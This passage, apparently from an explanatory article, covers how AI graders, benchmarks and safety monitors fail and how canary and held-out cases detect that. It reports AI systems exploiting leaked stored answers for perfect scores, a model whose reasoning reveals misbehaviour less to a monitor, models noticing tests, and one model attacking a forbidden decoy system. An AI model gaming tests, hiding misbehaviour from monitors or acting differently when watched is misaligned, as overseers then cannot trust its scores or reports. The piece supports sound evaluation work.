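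In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim about new cases. But the held-out gain came from two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the number of passes by one. Other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case changed the pass rate by at least 12 points.

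Held-out cases also don't protect against faulty labels. In one compliance suite, a data-processing error marked some violations as acceptable. The grader then counted correct answers as mistakes, so the model revising the prompt deleted correct rules about tax clauses. Held-out cases with the same error would have made the deletion look like an improvement.

A canary case is a test case that no system can pass without access to the reference answer, because that answer doesn't follow from the material. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, in a suite of 47 contract cases where one reference answer treated an ordinary punctuation mark as a serious violation. Some runs passed all 47 cases, but only because the systems had found stored answers. In an isolated environment, the score on the same task was 68.1%, so the perfect score was inflated by almost 32 points.

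A canary takes up only one case in a test suite, and it can reveal leaked answers even if the developer doesn't know how they leaked. It probably wouldn't detect a grader that had become slightly more lenient, and a system that recognized the canary could fail it deliberately.

Simple automatic checks can stop some bad revisions before testing, which uses most of the tokens (the units of text that language models process). In about 50 rounds of revision, Wahi's checks and tests rejected or reversed 13 changes. A language model had reviewed and approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate when Wahi's system tested them. In one run on the 100-case suite, writing and reviewing the change took about 15,000 tokens, while testing took about 45 million.

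### What developers publish about their graders

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2026, says that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in earlier reports. For comparison, it lists scores for some earlier models. OpenAI also retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them.

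The report corrects for one known weakness in grading. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. This removes some of the reward for length, but it wouldn't correct for other habits that the grader might overrate.

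The report's sections on safe responses, health and alignment don't show how often the graders agree with human reviewers, or whether they agree less often on the new model than on older ones. That matters because a grader can be accurate for one model but miss more faults in another. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehavior.

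As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, the true figures would be about 91 and 85. Some tests based on the models' actions also favor Astra. In one, Sol attacked a forbidden decoy system in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But without detection rates for each model on these tasks, readers can't tell how much of the drop in flags reflects a drop in misbehavior.

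Even a perfectly accurate grader can judge only what a system does during a test, which is a problem for outside evaluators if the system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days to test.

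Human checks are also most expensive where they may be most needed. RAND, an American research institute, reports that language-model graders agree poorly with expert judgment, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. Checks in these fields are more expensive because far fewer people can judge a laboratory protocol than can judge whether a film recommendation is clear.

### Which test detects which loss?

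The cheapest tests need no human labels, but they can't show whether a high score is deserved. A developer can use one set of human labels for most of the other tests.

| Test | Loss it can detect | Loss it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and ceiling checks, such as Medicare's topped-out test | Saturation | Score inflation that preserves the spread; scores in the wrong order | Very low |
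| Population stability index | A changed mix of cases or scores, which may threaten validity | A changed link between scores and performance | Very low |
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Wrong level; lost discrimination, with a check of each score band | Self-fulfilling predictions | Low, but outcomes can take years |
| Audit measure, including a second grader | Score inflation | Errors that both measures share | A second measurement of the same performance |
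| Audit items within a test | Inflation from familiar question patterns | Inflation that also affects the audit items | Writing and rotating new items |
| Rescoring saved outputs | A change in the grader's level or order | A policy's adaptation to an unchanged grader | A few hundred labels once, then repeated grading |
| Agreement with people on a random sample | A general fall in accuracy | Growing leniency that leaves agreement unchanged; rare exploited errors | About 900 labels per period to detect a fall from 85% to 80% |
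| Average human-minus-grader difference | Score inflation | Errors that cancel out; scores in the wrong order | No extra labels |
| Rank correlation with human scores | Lost discrimination | Scores that are all too high or too low | No extra labels if people give numerical scores |
| Extra labels for the highest scores | Inflation among outputs that training rewards | Good outputs with low scores | About 30 labels per period for a fall from 90% to 60% |
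| Frozen held-out cases | Inflation from overfitting to the tuning cases | Faulty labels in both sets | Often hundreds of cases for a precise result |
| Canary cases | Inflation from leaked answers | Gradual grader drift; lost discrimination | One case per suite |
| Open-ended expert testing | Faults that no criterion covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy | Small or rare changes | Experts' time before each release |
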